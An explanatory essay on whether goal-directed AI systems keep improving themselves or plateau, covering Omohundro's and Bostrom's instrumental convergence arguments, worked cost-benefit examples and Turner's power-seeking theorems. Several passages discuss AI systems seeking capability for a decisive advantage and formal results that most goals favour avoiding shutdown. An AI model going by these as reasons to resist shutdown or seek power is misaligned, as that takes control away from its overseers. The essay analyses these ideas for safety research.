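# Do goal-directed AI systems keep gaining capability because improvement serves their goals, or do they plateau?

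## What it means for a goal-directed system to gain capability, and to plateau

A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on an outcome it aims for. Examples include a chess engine that picks moves in order to win and an AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and works at a task until some stopping condition is met. Writers on AI safety have long argued that a sufficiently capable system of this kind would have reason to become more capable, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that this holds for almost any goal. Others doubt that the gains would last, because improvements may become harder to find as a system gets better.

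### Capability, goals and expected utility

A hypothetical parcel depot plans its van routes with a program. Every night the program receives the next day's 1,000 addresses and searches for the plan that should deliver the most parcels on time. With its current route-finder, the code that turns a list of addresses into an order of stops, about 900 of the 1,000 deliveries arrive on time. Tonight, unusually, the program also has a few spare hours of computing time, which it could use to improve tomorrow's routes or to rewrite the route-finder.

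Capability means how well a system can bring about outcomes across a range of tasks, with resources held fixed unless a writer states otherwise. To measure the program's capability, the depot would give it many different lists of addresses, keep the vans and the computer the same, and count the parcels delivered. The range matters because a planner that excels in the city may fail in the countryside. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extend the range to all computable tasks with the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance with more weight on simpler tasks. They use the score as a theoretical basis for general intelligence and do not try to calculate it. They also warn that real systems have jagged profiles, so a system can improve greatly on one kind of task without improving on another.

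A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. The program's final goal is to deliver parcels on time. Getting a better route-finder would be an instrumental goal, worth pursuing only because it helps deliver the parcels. An instrumental incentive is a reason that derives from a final goal in this way. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objects to calling such incentives "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge. For example, most people have good reasons to fill out a tax return, but few have a drive to do it.

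Whether the program has grounds to rewrite its route-finder is a matter of expected utility. Utility is a number attached to each outcome, higher for outcomes that serve the goal better. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over everything that might follow from it, of each outcome's probability times its utility. Let utility here be the total number of parcels on time over the days the depot will stay open. Polishing lifts tomorrow's count from 900 to 920 and changes nothing after that. Rewriting leaves tomorrow at 900 and has an even chance of success: if it works, every later day brings 940, and if it fails, every later day brings 900, which averages 920. Over N days,

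- polishing yields 920 + 900 × (N − 1) parcels;
- rewriting yields 900 + 920 × (N − 1) parcels.

Rewriting therefore comes out ahead by 20 × (N − 2) parcels. With one day left, polishing is ahead by 20. With two days left the options tie, and with thirty, rewriting is ahead by 560. The program's reason to improve follows from its goal, the odds and the number of days left, even though nobody gave it a wish to improve.

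A system can have a capability without fully using it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully an agent uses its capabilities by placing its actual performance on a scale from 0, for random action, to 1, for full use of those capabilities. Suppose random routes would get 300 parcels delivered on time, full use of the route-finder would get 900 delivered on time, and the program manages 750. Its goal-directedness is then (750 − 300) / (900 − 300), or 0.75. If the program later rose from 750 to 900, it would be using its existing capabilities more fully, not gaining new ones.

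Researchers disagree about how far such measures can reach. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures give odd results in some cases and cannot be computed in others, and because it is unclear what would count as a goal inside a model. Most of these problems don't arise for the depot's program, because its programmers wrote the goal down. The objection is stronger for a language model, which acquired its behaviour in training.

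### Having a reason, being able to act on it, and getting a return

Whether a goal-directed system keeps improving depends on whether it has a reason to improve, whether it can act on that reason, and whether working on improvement makes it more capable. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose the depot will stay open for thirty days, so that a rewrite would bring a net gain of 560 parcels. The program has a reason to rewrite itself, but it still won't do so if the depot installed it without permission to change its own files, or if it only ever compares routes with other routes and so never considers a rewrite. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates a system's capability from its access, meaning the channels through which it can affect anything, for a similar reason. The paper also cautions that an incentive in an idealised model does not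 show that a trained system will act on it, much less succeed.

Suppose the program now has access to its files, but its route-finder already produces routes that are almost as short as possible. The hundred late parcels are late because of roadworks and broken-down vans. The program still estimates a one-half chance that a rewrite will succeed, so it spends its spare hours on one, and the number of parcels delivered on time stays at 900. A system's incentive to improve depends on the return it expects, so it can have both the incentive and the means to rewrite itself and still gain no capability if the actual return is zero. If the program had accurately estimated how little its routes could be shortened, it would have had no incentive either.

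A system can also lack a reason to improve. If the depot closes for good tomorrow night, the program would waste the spare hours by rewriting itself, even if it had every permission and the rewrite were certain to work. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need for intelligence of its own. The program would be in that position if the depot bought finished routes from a dependable outside service.

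A system's first rewrite of itself may improve it a lot and its tenth hardly at all, so whether it keeps improving depends on the returns that remain after each gain. Growth models summarize the returns to research effort in a single number, r.

### Where a gain comes from

Suppose the depot's figure climbs from 900 to 940. The program may have rewritten its own route-finder, the software company that sells the program may have trained or written a better one, or the depot may have bought a faster computer or a feed of live traffic data. The manager sees 940 in every case, but only the program's own rewrite is self-improvement, in which a system's own actions make it, or a successor it builds, lastingly more capable. The software company's work is outside optimisation, which means improvement by developers, by their training algorithm or, for living things, by natural selection. The faster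 computer or data feed adds resources, and with the same resources as before, the program would be exactly as capable as it was.

Most of the growth in AI so far has come from developers and added resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware performance per dollar multiplies by about 1.5, spending on that hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3, meaning that a given result takes a third of the computation it took the year before. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They say any of the three figures could be off by a good margin. People ordered the chips and, for most of that period, people found the better algorithms, so a system with no goals would have gained just as much.

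Some cases are harder to classify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Although it produced its own training data, this was optimisation from outside, because its developers set it to practise and the program never weighed practice against other uses of its time. Many researchers use "self-improvement" more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, applies the term wherever a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, as judged by an evaluator such as a proof checker, a test suite or another model. This definition includes a chatbot that corrects a mistake in its own draft, even though that gain is lost when the conversation ends.

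Self-improvement becomes recursive when each gain makes further gains easier to find. If a program improved its route-finder thirty times, those would be thirty separate gains, because a better route-finder doesn't help it write code. If it instead improved the part of itself that writes and tests code, the next rewrite would be easier. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines the criterion as whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applies a similar test to laboratories, where agents often make training or running models more efficient without changing the research process itself.

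As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the loop can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, and doesn't require a single program that edits its own source code. The AI company Anthropic describes such a loop in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and they run experiments towards goals that someone else has set. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust, and their review of the code has become a bottleneck. The aim of building a better model can belong entirely to the company in such a loop, so AI helping to improve AI is not, by itself, evidence that any AI system wants or seeks improvement.

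### Slowdown, ceiling, temporary plateau and exhausted test

A plateau is a stated period in which capability, on a stated measure, stops rising or rises too little to matter. In practice, people use the word for four different things. We can tell them apart by measuring, once a year, how many stops the depot's program can plan a near-perfect route for within an hour on the same computer.

*Slowdown.* The yearly capability figures are 200, 320, 380, 420 and 450, so capability rises every year, by 120, then 60, 40 and 30. The nth gain is 120/n, and sums of that form have no upper limit, so if the pattern continued, capability would eventually pass any number. But reaching 1,000 would take about 440 years, and a depot manager could fairly call that a plateau.

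Whether progress appears to slow also depends on whether it is measured per year or per unit of computation. Suppose each step in capability takes ten times as much computation as the last, so that successive steps take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units. If the supply of computation also grows tenfold a year, capability rises by one step every year, even though each unit of computation adds less than it did the year before.

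*Ceiling.* The figures run 200, 320, 380, 410, 425. Each gain is half the one before, and the total can approach 440 but never pass it, however much effort goes in. Some ceilings are mathematical; for example, no planner can find a route shorter than the shortest one. Genewein and colleagues expect physics and the theory of computation to set such limits for every AI system, though the limits may be far above anything engineers can build. The first three figures are the same as in the slowdown, so an observer in the third year could not have known which of the two was under way.

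*Temporary plateau.* The figures run 200, 320, 320, 320, 460. Here the method had run dry and somebody found a new one. Something similar happened to the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day. It stayed constant from 2021 through 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 had reached eight times its 2024 level. Anyone who looked at the four flat years and inferred a ceiling would have been wrong. (The measure is a rough one. It tracks the output of engineers with their tools, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.)

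*Exhausted test.* The program's actual figures are 200, 320, 400, 520 and 680, with no sign of levelling off. The depot judges it by a fixed set of 100 routing problems, evenly spread in size up to 400 stops, and two of the largest have misprinted answers. The scores are 50, 80, 98, 98 and 98. They level off while capability keeps rising because the test has no harder questions. Flawed questions are also why real benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often level off somewhat short of 100%.

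Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 tests of language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the models are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, and it may still distinguish between better models. They measure saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The result is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error.

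On a test of 100 questions where the best model scores 98% and the fifth-best 95%, the index is 0.87, which counts as high saturation. That result depends on treating the 100 questions as if they were only ten, which Akhtar and colleagues do so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. If all 100 questions are counted, the same scores give 0.26, or low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues varied such settings, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than half kept the same label. The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation by itself, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. Five models scoring between 27% and 30% on that test would produce an index of 0.98, though each fails at least 70 of the questions.

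## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to become more capable

The depot's program had a reason to rewrite its route-finder because a better one would get more parcels delivered over the next thirty days. The same reasoning applies to a program that plays chess or trades shares, since improving it would bring more wins or profits. Omohundro made this a general argument about AI systems, and several writers have since restated it.

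### The premises

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, considers a system that predicts the results of its actions and takes those it expects to serve its goal best. Changing its own software or hardware is one such action. Some changes would do damage, but others would help the system reach its goal for the rest of its existence, so their benefits can be very large. He concludes that almost all AI systems would have a "drive" to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A more efficient search algorithm would help it in every future game, so it has a reason to improve its code even though nobody has told it to.

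The argument needs four premises:

- *Foresight.* The system can predict what a change to itself would do.
- *Lasting benefit.* Some changes would serve its goal over its whole future.
- *Net gain.* For at least some of these changes, the benefit exceeds the cost.
- *Goal survival.* The changed system will still pursue the same goal.

If a change meets all four conditions, the system has an instrumental incentive to make it. The goal can be almost anything, as long as greater capability helps achieve it.

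Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that more rational and intelligent agents tend to make better decisions, which makes them more likely to achieve their final goals, so he expects "cognitive enhancement" to become an instrumental goal for many types of agent. He treats it as one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* repeats the point, and a commentary on his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies accepts cognitive enhancement as a plausible example. Bostrom's claim is more cautious than Omohundro's, since he writes of "many" agents rather than "almost all" and lists circumstances in which an agent would prefer to know less or be less intelligent.

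Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AIs to drivers, who are headed to countless destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would try to improve itself to find better solutions to all its other problems. They add that an AI descended from today's language models might also come to value being larger or smarter for its own sake. Such an AI would seek capability even if the instrumental argument failed.

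The argument applies only to fairly advanced systems, because it assumes that a system can predict the effects of changing itself, and that takes capability too. Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it. Omohundro expects a system that understands itself poorly to begin by studying itself to build a better model, but it would first have to see that such a model would be useful.

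The argument needs the goal-survival premise because a lasting change can also do lasting harm. In a talk on his paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that a modification that subtly altered a system's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. He therefore expects such systems to think carefully before modifying themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect an AI to design better versions of itself only as far as it can keep them aligned with its own preferences. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the premise and argues that an AI might refuse to improve itself because its goals might not survive the change.

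### When a gain is worth its cost

Suppose an agent makes 10 units a day and wants to make as many as it can before a deadline. It can first take a five-day course, during which it makes nothing, and then make 12 units a day. If N days remain, working straight through yields 10N units and studying first yields 12 × (N − 5). Studying first yields more only when N is more than 30. With 25 days left, for example, the agent would make 250 units by working straight through and 240 by studying first.

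Suppose the agent now has 100 days and a series of five-day courses that it can take only in order. The first raises output by 20%, the second by 10% and the third by 5%.

| Courses taken | Days left for work | Units per day | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 95 | 12 | 1,140 |
| 20% and 10% | 90 | 13.2 | 1,188 |
| 20%, 10% and 5% | 85 | 13.86 | 1,178.1 |

The agent takes the 20% and 10% courses and declines the 5% course, which would leave it about ten units worse off overall. It stops improving on day 10 and works at the same rate for the remaining ninety days. The argument still holds for this agent, because greater capability would serve its goal, it foresees the effects of study accurately, and its goal would survive. But the argument only gives it a reason to study, which has to be weighed against the work it would miss while studying. For the 5% course,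 the missed work outweighs the gain.

In general, a course that takes s days and raises output by a fraction g is worth taking if more than s(1 + g)/g days remain. That threshold is 30 days for the 20% course, 55 for the 10% course and 105 for the 5% course, so an agent with 200 days would take all three. It would then have 185 days left and would decline a course offering 2.5%, which is worth taking only if more than 205 days remain.

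Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that a system spends resources on an efficiency gain only once but benefits from it for the rest of its life, so the gain is worth more the sooner the system makes it. If the agent took only the 20% course, it would make 1,140 units by taking it immediately, but 1,040 by working for fifty days first. The same paper also describes a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a little more would do equal good in any use. The agent should therefore stop studying once another course would add no more than the work it displaces.

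The agent can stop improving even if it has no deadline. Suppose it could work forever, but each day there is a 1% chance that someone shuts it down permanently. After the 20% and 10% courses, it can expect to make 1,320 more units if it goes straight to work and about 1,318 if it takes the 5% course first, so it again declines the course. An agent that cared 1% less about each day than the one before would make the same choice. This preference for early results is called discounting, and Bostrom lists a high discount rate among the reasons even an all-powerful AI might leave some technology undeveloped.

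Some agents do best by giving up some capability. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Once settled, it has little use for complex information processing. Bostrom likewise weighs the benefits of a new technology against the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with existing tools.

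Improvements can also come to take less time, and the agent may then improve much further. Suppose the 10% course also taught the agent to study twice as fast, so that the 5% course took only two and a half days. The agent would now take it and finish with about 1,213 units instead of 1,188. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that gathers resources from space. If each expansion makes the next one easier, the AI might keep expanding indefinitely even though each addition is worth much less than the last. Whether AI research works this way is an empirical question that the argument from goals cannot settle.

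According to Bostrom, improvement would be most valuable to an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals and so be able to shape the long-run future, a benefit that would far outweigh almost any delay for study. He says that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would put a very high value on cognitive enhancement. Most agents are not in that position, and the size of their incentive depends on their circumstances.

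The same calculation can include the risk that a course changes the agent's goal, which would make everything the agent produces afterwards worthless by its present standard. The 20% course is still worth taking if that risk is below about 12%, because the agent would be giving up a certain 1,000 units for a chance at 1,140. For the 10% course the limit is about 4%. As the gains shrink, the agent can tolerate less risk to its goal, so it may stop improving earlier than it would if the courses took time but carried no such risk.

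### The value of free information

Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for much the same reason that they value intelligence. Mathematicians have proved a version of the claim about information. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits L. J. Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967) with separately proving that free information never has negative expected utility for an agent that updates by conditionalization. Such an agent, after learning a piece of evidence, gives each claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the evidence was true.

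Suppose the agent with 100 days thinks the 20% course has a one in four chance of working and otherwise does nothing. Studying would yield 1,140 units if the course works and 950 if it doesn't, a weighted average of 997.5. Working straight through yields 1,000, so the agent skips the course. Now suppose the agent can first learn, from a free and perfectly reliable test, whether the course will work. It will study if the result is good and go straight to work if it isn't, so it can expect 0.25 × 1,140 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,035 units, which makes the test worth 35 units to it.

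The general proof compares two quantities. Let P(E) be the probability that the observation has result E, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of act A given that result.

- An agent that chooses without looking gets the highest value, over all acts A, of the sum of P(E) × EU(A | E) over all results.
- An agent that looks first gets the sum, over all results, of P(E) × the highest value of EU(A | E).

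The informed agent can choose a different act for each result, but the uninformed agent has to choose one act for all of them. The best act for each result is at least as good as any act fixed in advance, so the informed agent's total can't be lower. *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value* (1997) adds that looking is strictly better exactly when at least one possible result could change the choice. If the agent already knew that the course would raise output by either 10% or 20%, it would study either way, so the test would be worth nothing.

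The theorem directly supports one part of Omohundro's argument. He expects an AI to investigate itself before it changes anything, and a test of whether a change will work provides the kind of information the theorem covers. The agent would even give up some working time to run the test. If the test took three days, testing first would yield an expected 1,003.5 units, slightly more than the 1,000 from working straight through. If it took four days, the expected yield would be 993, and the agent would do better to skip it.

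Good's proof gives weaker support to the broader claim that an agent has reason to become more capable. The agent in the proof can gain knowledge but not skill, because it is assumed to reason perfectly from whatever it already knows. It would have no use for a faster processor or a better search algorithm, since neither provides new information about the world. Real systems can benefit from both because their time and memory are limited, but the case for improving them rests on the expected gain, not on Good's proof.

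Even for information, the theorem has conditions that can fail:

- *The information must be free.* According to Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, the received view is that every apparent exception hides a cost of learning, which the agent should weigh against the better choice it makes possible.
- *Knowing must not change what the acts are worth.* *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the case of someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the villain is. That would spoil the novel, so this reader rationally prefers to choose without knowing.
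- *The agent must expect to reason well afterwards.* The proof assumes that its future self will update correctly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.
- *Its probabilities must be precise.* Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that, under plausible existing decision theories, the result doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as an agent that puts the chance of success somewhere between 10% and 40%.

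Other people's predictions can also make knowledge harmful. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick with no evidence either way, and puts a dollar in that box. Somebody who saw this hands you a note that claims to name the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is right. You can expect to get the dollar if you leave the note unread, but if you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. A defender of the theorem can call the missing ten cents a hidden cost, but then "free" means little more than "harmless", and the theorem is much weaker than it seemed.

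Bostrom mentions both kinds of failure when he qualifies his argument. An agent may have a final goal that includes not knowing certain facts. Ignorance can also be an advantage when others can see what an agent knows. For example, a cashier who visibly doesn't know the code to the safe is a poor target for a robber. Bostrom thinks the same can be true of intelligence, so an agent might choose to stay simple if that would make its partners trust it more.

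### Goals that give no such reason

Omohundro's conclusion applies to almost all AI systems, and the exceptions show what the argument requires of a goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions as exceptions the goals of using few resources, being unintelligent, and deferring to a more capable AI with the same goals.

The clearest exception is an AI whose goal is to be unintelligent. Becoming more intelligent would work against that goal, so the lasting-benefit premise is false for this AI. Bostrom remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

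An AI that aims to use few resources may or may not have a reason to improve itself, depending on the period its goal covers. Suppose rewriting its code would use 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity and then save one kilowatt-hour a day. An AI that aimed to use as little electricity as possible today would leave its code alone, but one that aimed to use as little as possible over the next year would make the change, because the savings would exceed the initial use after fifty days. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to seek efficient algorithms because they would help it win more games, but an AI whose only goal was to save energy could have just as strong a reason.

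An AI that defers to a more capable system with the same goal has little reason to improve itself, much like the agent in Bostrom's argument that can rely on expert advice. It may still have a reason to help the other system improve, since extra capability there would do the most for their shared goal. The incentive to improve either system disappears only if the more capable one can do the whole job so well that no one could want it done better.

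A limited goal reduces the incentive to become more capable but doesn't always remove it. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to count them repeatedly, since each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. It would keep checking only while no other action had a higher expected utility. If checking made the outcome even slightly worse by the standard of its goal, the AI would soon stop and would have no further use for greater capability.

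Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a modest disposition would last. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page from the companion to their book, they argue that an AI content with a good-enough result would have no objection to building a harder-working AI to do the job, or even to removing its own laziness. This shows that such an AI might become more ambitious if that were the easiest route, but not that it would have a reason to prefer that route. If redesigning itself were more trouble than doing the job, it would do the job without changing itself.

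Yudkowsky and Soares stress the word "almost" in "almost any goal" because they accept that a superhuman AI could, in principle, care deeply about people. But even that AI would have a reason to improve itself, since it could help people more if it were more capable. The argument concerns whether systems will seek capability, and it applies to an AI devoted to medical research as much as to one that makes paperclips.

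"Almost any goal" is also hard to make precise. There are infinitely many possible goals, and nobody can say what share are exceptions without first deciding which goals to count and how to weight them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments "primarily philosophical". They and others have since tried to replace the informal claim with theorems.

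### People who do not try to improve

In his talk, Omohundro called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and cited the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion, as evidence. But many people never buy anything from that industry, turn down demanding careers, and make no effort to reason better. Some impair their thinking for an evening's pleasure. A few have even thought learning dangerous. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that the more learned people became, the fitter they would be to act for Satan. If self-improvement serves almost any goal, it is puzzling that so many intelligent beings with goals show so little interest in it. Häggström's (2018) *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* examines "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four possible weaknesses in the framework.

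Once costs are included, the argument would predict much of this behaviour. Suppose a four-year degree would raise someone's income by 20%. By the same formula as for the agent's courses, and ignoring fees and interest, the degree pays only if more than 24 years of working life remain. Someone who cares only about money should therefore enrol with forty working years left, but not with twenty. Most people also value next year's income less than this year's, which makes study even less attractive. Bostrom thinks that all of his qualifications to the argument often apply to humans, who can rely on other people's expertise and sometimes prefer not to know things.

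People sometimes trade capability for pleasure, which is also consistent with the argument. In the argument, capability is valuable only as a means, so an agent should give some of it up whenever it gets enough of what it wants for its own sake in return, just as people spend money on a holiday even though money is useful to them.

Drawbacks and pleasures don't explain every case where people fail to improve themselves. Some people know that an easy change, such as sleeping more, would help them with nearly everything they care about, and they still don't make it. The usual reply is that people are poor examples of expected-utility maximisers. Their wishes conflict and shift from day to day, and they often act out of habit or fatigue. Omohundro's argument is about systems that choose the actions they expect to serve their goals best, so people who don't do that aren't counterexamples.

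The reply defends the argument by narrowing its scope. If people fall outside that scope because they don't reliably maximise expected utility, so does any AI that is like them in this respect. Today's language models may resemble people in this way, since they learned much of their behaviour from human writing. Even if an AI with a clear goal and good judgement would have a reason to improve, most advanced AI systems may not be like that.

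Omohundro argues that such systems would become more rational over time. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors in a market or in nature tend to exploit such faults, but this creates pressure to fix only the faults they have found. An AI that examined its own design could look for all its faults, including those nobody had exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove each one, if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and so to behave more and more like an ideal maximiser.

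Bostrom is less convinced. He accepts that a clever bookmaker could arrange a set of bets that guaranteed a loss to anyone whose probabilities were inconsistent. But an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of putting its beliefs in order. An agent without a precise goal also takes a risk if it writes one down, because it might leave out something it values and be unable to add it back. Like the reason to take another course of study, the reason to become more rational therefore depends on the effort and risk involved and on the agent's circumstances. A system that starts out with inconsistent beliefs or an imprecise goal may have good reason to leave them partly unresolved.

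In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that some people stop working once they have earned a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. On this view, it doesn't matter much if many AI systems stop seeking more, provided that a few don't. This claim is weaker than Omohundro's, and examples of unambitious people don't refute it. Yudkowsky adds that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. The pressure towards greater capability would then come from the company's goals rather than the AI's own.

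## What the formal results on instrumental incentives prove

In a mathematical model, researchers can define exactly which goals count, what the agent can do and what "almost any goal" means, then prove that most goals favour a certain choice. The main theorems of this kind are about keeping options open and gathering resources. None is directly about self-improvement, so using them to argue that AI systems will seek to improve themselves requires further assumptions.

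### Most goals favour the branch with more outcomes

The best-known results use a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its current state. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate sets how much later rewards count. At a rate of 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest total discounted reward.

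Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to one room, and the right path leads to three. The robot can't leave a room once it enters, and it cares only about the reward in that room. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each room has a one in four chance of being the best. The best room will therefore be on the right three times in four, and the robot should go right in those cases.

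Counting gives the same answer without probabilities. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these arrangements and on the right in 18. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define "most" by this kind of count. They call the set of all arrangements of a reward function its orbit. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other.

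Their theorem compares two actions available in the agent's present state. Going right is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate, if two conditions hold:

- *Copy.* Swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every possible future after going left into a possible future after going right. A future here means which states the agent visits and when.
- *No third way.* No other action in the present state leads to any of the states on either side.

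The robot's fork meets both conditions, because we can swap the corridor with the hall and the left-hand room with one of the three on the right. The other two rooms on the right have no counterpart on the left, so the reverse claim, that most reward functions favour going left, is false.

A second version of the theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The timing of visits to states doesn't matter here, so it is enough to compare the states, or repeating cycles of states, in which the agent could settle. Turner and colleagues use this version to discuss shutdown, which modellers often represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in many other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves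 thousands of places the agent could end up.

The paper also defines power, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s at discount rate γ, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a room with no exit has a power of 0.5. The hall has a power of 0.75, which is the average of the highest of three random draws.

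Moving to a state with more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one step leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to everything the other does and more, but going there is a detour for most reward functions and optimal for only a third of them.

### When self-improvement counts as the larger branch

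Suppose instead that the robot upgrades itself if it goes right and stays as it is if it goes left. We would need to add several things to the model before the theorem could show that most goals favour the upgrade.

The state has to include the robot's own abilities. A modeller can include physical abilities, for instance by adding actions that work only after the robot has fitted a longer arm. Better thinking is harder to include, because an agent that follows an optimal policy already makes the best possible decision in every state.

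The upgraded robot must also be able to reach a counterpart of everything it could have reached without the upgrade, and just as soon. Improvement usually takes time, and any delay breaks the copy condition. Suppose the delay reduces each reward on the right to 80% of its value. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of cases in which the robot should go right falls from 75% to 60%. The share is 50% if rewards keep two-thirds of their value, and if they keep less than that, the robot should stay unimproved under most goals. The average-reward version of the theorem avoids this problem only because a finite delay doesn't change an average over an unlimited future. Delay can still matter to an agent that has a deadline or might be shut down next month.

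Declining the upgrade must also close off options. If the robot could decline today and upgrade tomorrow, waiting would keep all of its options open.

Finally, the extra outcomes give the upgrade an advantage only if the upgraded robot can choose among them, and does so according to the goal it had before. The model guarantees this because one reward function covers both branches and the agent acts optimally throughout. It therefore assumes the informal argument's premise that the goal survives the upgrade. Suppose instead that the upgrade's effects were unpredictable, so that chance picked one of the three rooms on the right. The robot would then compare the reward on the left with the average of the three on the right, and with evenly spread rewards each side would come out ahead half the time.

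Turner and colleagues come closer to modeling self-improvement in an appendix on agents with limited knowledge. They replace the optimal policy in the definition of power with the best policy the agent knows. In their example, the agent can quickly find three of five final states by trial and error, but reaching each of the other two requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the agent's power is 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach three of the final states, and about 0.83 once it can reach all five. The environment stays the same, so the whole increase comes from the agent's greater competence.

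This makes precise the idea that capability helps with many goals. It doesn't show that the agent would choose to become more capable, because learning isn't one of the actions it chooses between. The example also shows that limited and ideal agents can seek power in opposite directions. One side has two easily found states, and the other has one easily found state and two hidden ones. An agent that hasn't found the hidden states gains more power by heading for the first side, while a fully informed agent gains more by heading for the second.

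### Decision rules that are not optimal

Real systems rarely act optimally, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that similar tendencies appear without optimality. The paper considers any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. A rule is retargetable if rearranging the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In a simplified Pac-Man, for example, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four make a fruit the best.

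The general theorem applies when each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes can be turned into n different settings that favour the larger set, and no two starting settings produce the same one. In each orbit, at least n times as many settings then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For the robot's fork n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6. The original theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the right as the left.

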